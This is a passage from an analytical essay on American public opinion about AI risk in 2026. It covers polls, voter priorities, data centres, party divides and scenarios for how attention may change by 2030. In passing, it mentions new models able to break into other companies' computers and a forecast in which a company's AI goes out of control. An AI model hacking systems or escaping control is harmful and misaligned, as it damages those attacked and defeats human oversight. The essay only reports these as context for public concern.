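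Max Roser, who founded the statistics website Our World in Data, checked whether such results depend on how pollsters phrase their questions. His *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys from 2026, all of which found more negative than positive views. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ratio between the two groups rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. In an Ipsos survey from October, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

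Answers still depended a good deal on how the question was worded. Pew let respondents say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent said more good.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. He warns that polls of volunteers can be badly wrong, and cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random panel, 3 per cent agreed. His comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Americans dislike AI than YouGov's polls or the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, which rely on volunteers. The comparison cannot show whether the September surge changed anything, since four of the five surveys came before it.

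### Why worried people vote on prices

Most Americans want the government to act on AI. In September, eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But when AP-NORC asked a few weeks later which issues mattered most to their vote, only 35 per cent included AI.

Both results can be true because people can express concern about any number of issues but must choose among them when they vote. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters worry about AI, and all 70 rank it fifth, behind prices, health care, war and crime. A poll about concern would show 70 per cent, but AI might not decide a single vote.

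People also encounter prices every week. Energy cost 20.4 per cent more in September 2026 than a year earlier, and petrol prices rose 9.1 per cent in that month alone, according to *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026). Households can see these increases in their bills, but they cannot check how close a laboratory is to losing control of a model, and they may suspect that their member of Congress can't either. People who want something done about AI can still think that petrol prices are more urgent.

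An issue also affects votes only when voters see a difference between the candidates on it. In a September poll by the health research organisation KFF, 42 per cent of registered voters trusted the Democrats more on health care costs and 22 per cent trusted the Republicans more. No comparable gap is obvious for AI. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but Ted Cruz was alarmed too, and governors in both parties were turning against data centres.

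Data centres are the AI issue that came closest to deciding votes. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, describes an advertisement by Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. The advertisement was about big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up", an easy message to understand in a state with a history of coal mining.

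### Will people get used to it?

Daily use keeps AI on people's minds but may also make it less interesting to them. In Chapman's survey, those who used AI a lot worried about it less. David Brancaccio, who reported the results for Marketplace, could not tell whether using AI makes people trust it or whether optimists use it more. Worry should fall as AI spreads if using it calms people, but later users will stay worried if optimists simply adopted it first. The national trend favours the second explanation, since Pew found people no less concerned in 2026 than in 2023, although far more of them were using AI.

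People are less likely to get used to a risk that keeps changing. AI companies release new models every few months, and some can do things their predecessors could not, such as breaking into another company's computers. As long as that continues, journalists will have something new to report. If progress stalled for two years, this source of attention would disappear, and the warnings would start to look exaggerated.

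Warnings with dates can lose credibility when the dates pass. Dario Amodei warned that agents might take over the internet between March and September 2027, and Coxon warned that extinction could come by the end of the decade. Both said "could" or "might", so an uneventful 2027 or 2030 would not prove either of them wrong. Many listeners will still remember that a deadline passed, as some did in 2024. Sceptics can already cite the encryption rumour of November 2026 as an example.

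### Jobs, war and recession

Losing work to AI would hold people's attention longer than news coverage. In Pew's April survey, 36 per cent of Americans called unemployment a very big problem, up from 25 per cent early in 2025, though many of them may have had causes other than AI in mind. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports rising concern among young adults, who fear for jobs. If they find it hard to start a career, they could keep AI an issue through several elections.

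A recession could increase or reduce public attention to AI risk. Worry about global warming fell after 2007 as unemployment rose, but AI, unlike global warming, could plausibly cause the recession. If investors lost faith in AI and the resulting crash caused a recession, people would be angry with the companies but less inclined to believe that superintelligence was near. A recession that people blamed on automation would make them more afraid of AI, at least of its effect on work.

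Wars displace other subjects quickly, but often not for long. In Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), 29 per cent of voters answering an open-ended question about the most important issue in March 2026 mentioned Iran, war or foreign policy. By June the figure was 15 per cent, and the economy was the top issue again at 34 per cent. In Gallup's polling (2026), the share of Americans who named an economic problem as the country's most important rose from 25 per cent in February to 36 per cent in June. Fuel prices, which almost nobody had named in February, made up four points of the June figure.

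AI risk had its largest surge of public attention during the war in Iran and in the middle of an election campaign, so attention to it can evidently grow during crises of ordinary size. Bryce and colleagues identified 14 signal events in two decades of American news about risk. Only two, the "War on Terror" and COVID-19, spread across several kinds of risk news and drew coverage away from others. A war over Taiwan or another pandemic might also draw coverage away from AI risk.

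### Laws, parties and election money

New laws can reduce public concern whether or not they solve the problem. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55 per cent of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote. Congress passed a modest gun law in June, and by October the figure had fallen by 17 points, according to Gallup. The passage of time may explain as much of that fall as the law does. The evidence so far suggests that government action on AI has not had this effect. Americans still wanted more regulation a year after President Biden's executive order, though few of them can have known what was in it. A well-publicised act of Congress or a treaty with China would better test whether such action reduces concern.

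Party loyalty can change how worried people feel even when conditions barely change. Gracia and Shepard report that in May 2024, with Biden in office, 80 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats considered inflation a very big problem. By April 2026, with Trump in office, 55 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats did. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* notes that Republicans' average worry across 16 issues fell sharply in Trump's second year.

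If AI follows that pattern, Republicans who now dismiss the danger might rediscover it in 2029 under a Democratic president. Climate change is the worse precedent, because its party gap has lasted through several presidents, and 63 per cent of Democrats but only 14 per cent of Republicans call it a very big problem. The gap on AI is much smaller. In the Pew results that Roser cites, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Worry about AI's effect on the environment has grown in both parties, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). The parties differ more over the risk of catastrophe, and that gap will probably grow if Trump keeps calling the danger a hoax.

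Organised groups make it unlikely that public attention will disappear as completely as it did in 2016–2021. Hardly anyone was trying to reach the public during the first wave, whereas campaigners in 2026 had staff, money and mailing lists. Election spending is less certain to sustain attention. Political funds on both sides of the argument over AI laws had millions of dollars to spend, but they can frighten politicians without telling voters anything about AI. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's fund, Fairshake, spent well over $100 million on congressional races, and most of its advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency.

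Politicians' beliefs about voters also matter. In April, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. They may have changed their minds by the autumn, but Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which voters in both parties had the same two priorities, neither of which was AI.

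### Three courses to 2030

Public attention to AI risk could become permanent and begin to decide votes, keep rising and falling from a higher base, or collapse. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements, chosen so that ordinary sampling error alone would not cause a result to cross them.

| Sign | AI becomes a voting issue | Waves from a higher base | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who call AI the most important problem (1% in July 2026) | 5% or more through most of 2028 | 1–4%, with short jumps | Too few to report |
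| Americans who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction (34% in August 2026) | Above 50% | 30–50%, rising in steps | Below 25% |
| Americans who follow news of AI companies' warnings (69% in September 2026) | Above 50% even in quiet months | Below 50%, rising again after incidents | Below 30%, even after an incident |
| Candidates in the 2028 presidential election | Campaign on opposing AI policies | Mention AI mainly after incidents | Hardly mention it |

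AI would most likely become a voting issue through heavy job losses, or through an accident that hurt many people and that the companies could not quickly fix. The parties would also have to disagree about the remedy. An early sign would be Pew adding AI to its list of national problems. Another would be newspapers keeping up their coverage of AI's dangers in months without model releases or resignations. The drawback for people who want AI to become a voting issue is that issues that decide elections usually divide the parties, which makes laws harder to pass.

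Public attention to AI risk would collapse only if progress slowed visibly, the dates given in the warnings of 2026 passed without incident, and a law or treaty persuaded people that somebody was in charge. Even without those changes, a pandemic or a war between great powers could draw attention away from the subject for a year or two. Campaign groups would then dismiss staff, and newspapers would move their AI reporters to other work. Attention might still return quickly, because public awareness fades more slowly than news coverage.

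Public attention to AI risk will most likely continue to come in waves, but from a higher base. It settled above its starting point after 2023, and the reasons for its return, such as new models, lawsuits and data centres, are still there. Interest in extinction may fall further between peaks than interest in other dangers. People who work with AI every day will keep arguing about jobs and children, while talk of superintelligence may return only after another break-in or resignation, as it did in 2026.

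Few published forecasts address the question, and the best known does not favour this course. In *AI 2027*, the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem reaches 20 per cent by October 2027, after a newspaper reveals that a company's newest AI is out of control. By the standard in the table, that would make AI a voting issue. The scenario's lead writer soon came to think its pace was too fast, so even if he is right about how the public would react, the reaction may come later. The United States Energy Information Administration expects commercial users, including offices, shops and data centres, to need 2.8 per cent more electricity in 2027 than in 2026, according to EconoTimes. It links the growth partly to data centres, so local complaints about bills and land should continue.

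Pollsters could get a better idea of whether attention will last by repeating their September 2026 questions word for word before the end of 2027, once in a quiet month and again after the next serious incident. If the share of people following the news fell in the quiet month and recovered after the incident, while worry about human survival barely changed, public opinion on AI would resemble public opinion on climate change after 2017. If both fell and the incident didn't reverse the decline, it would look more like the public's response to bird flu.
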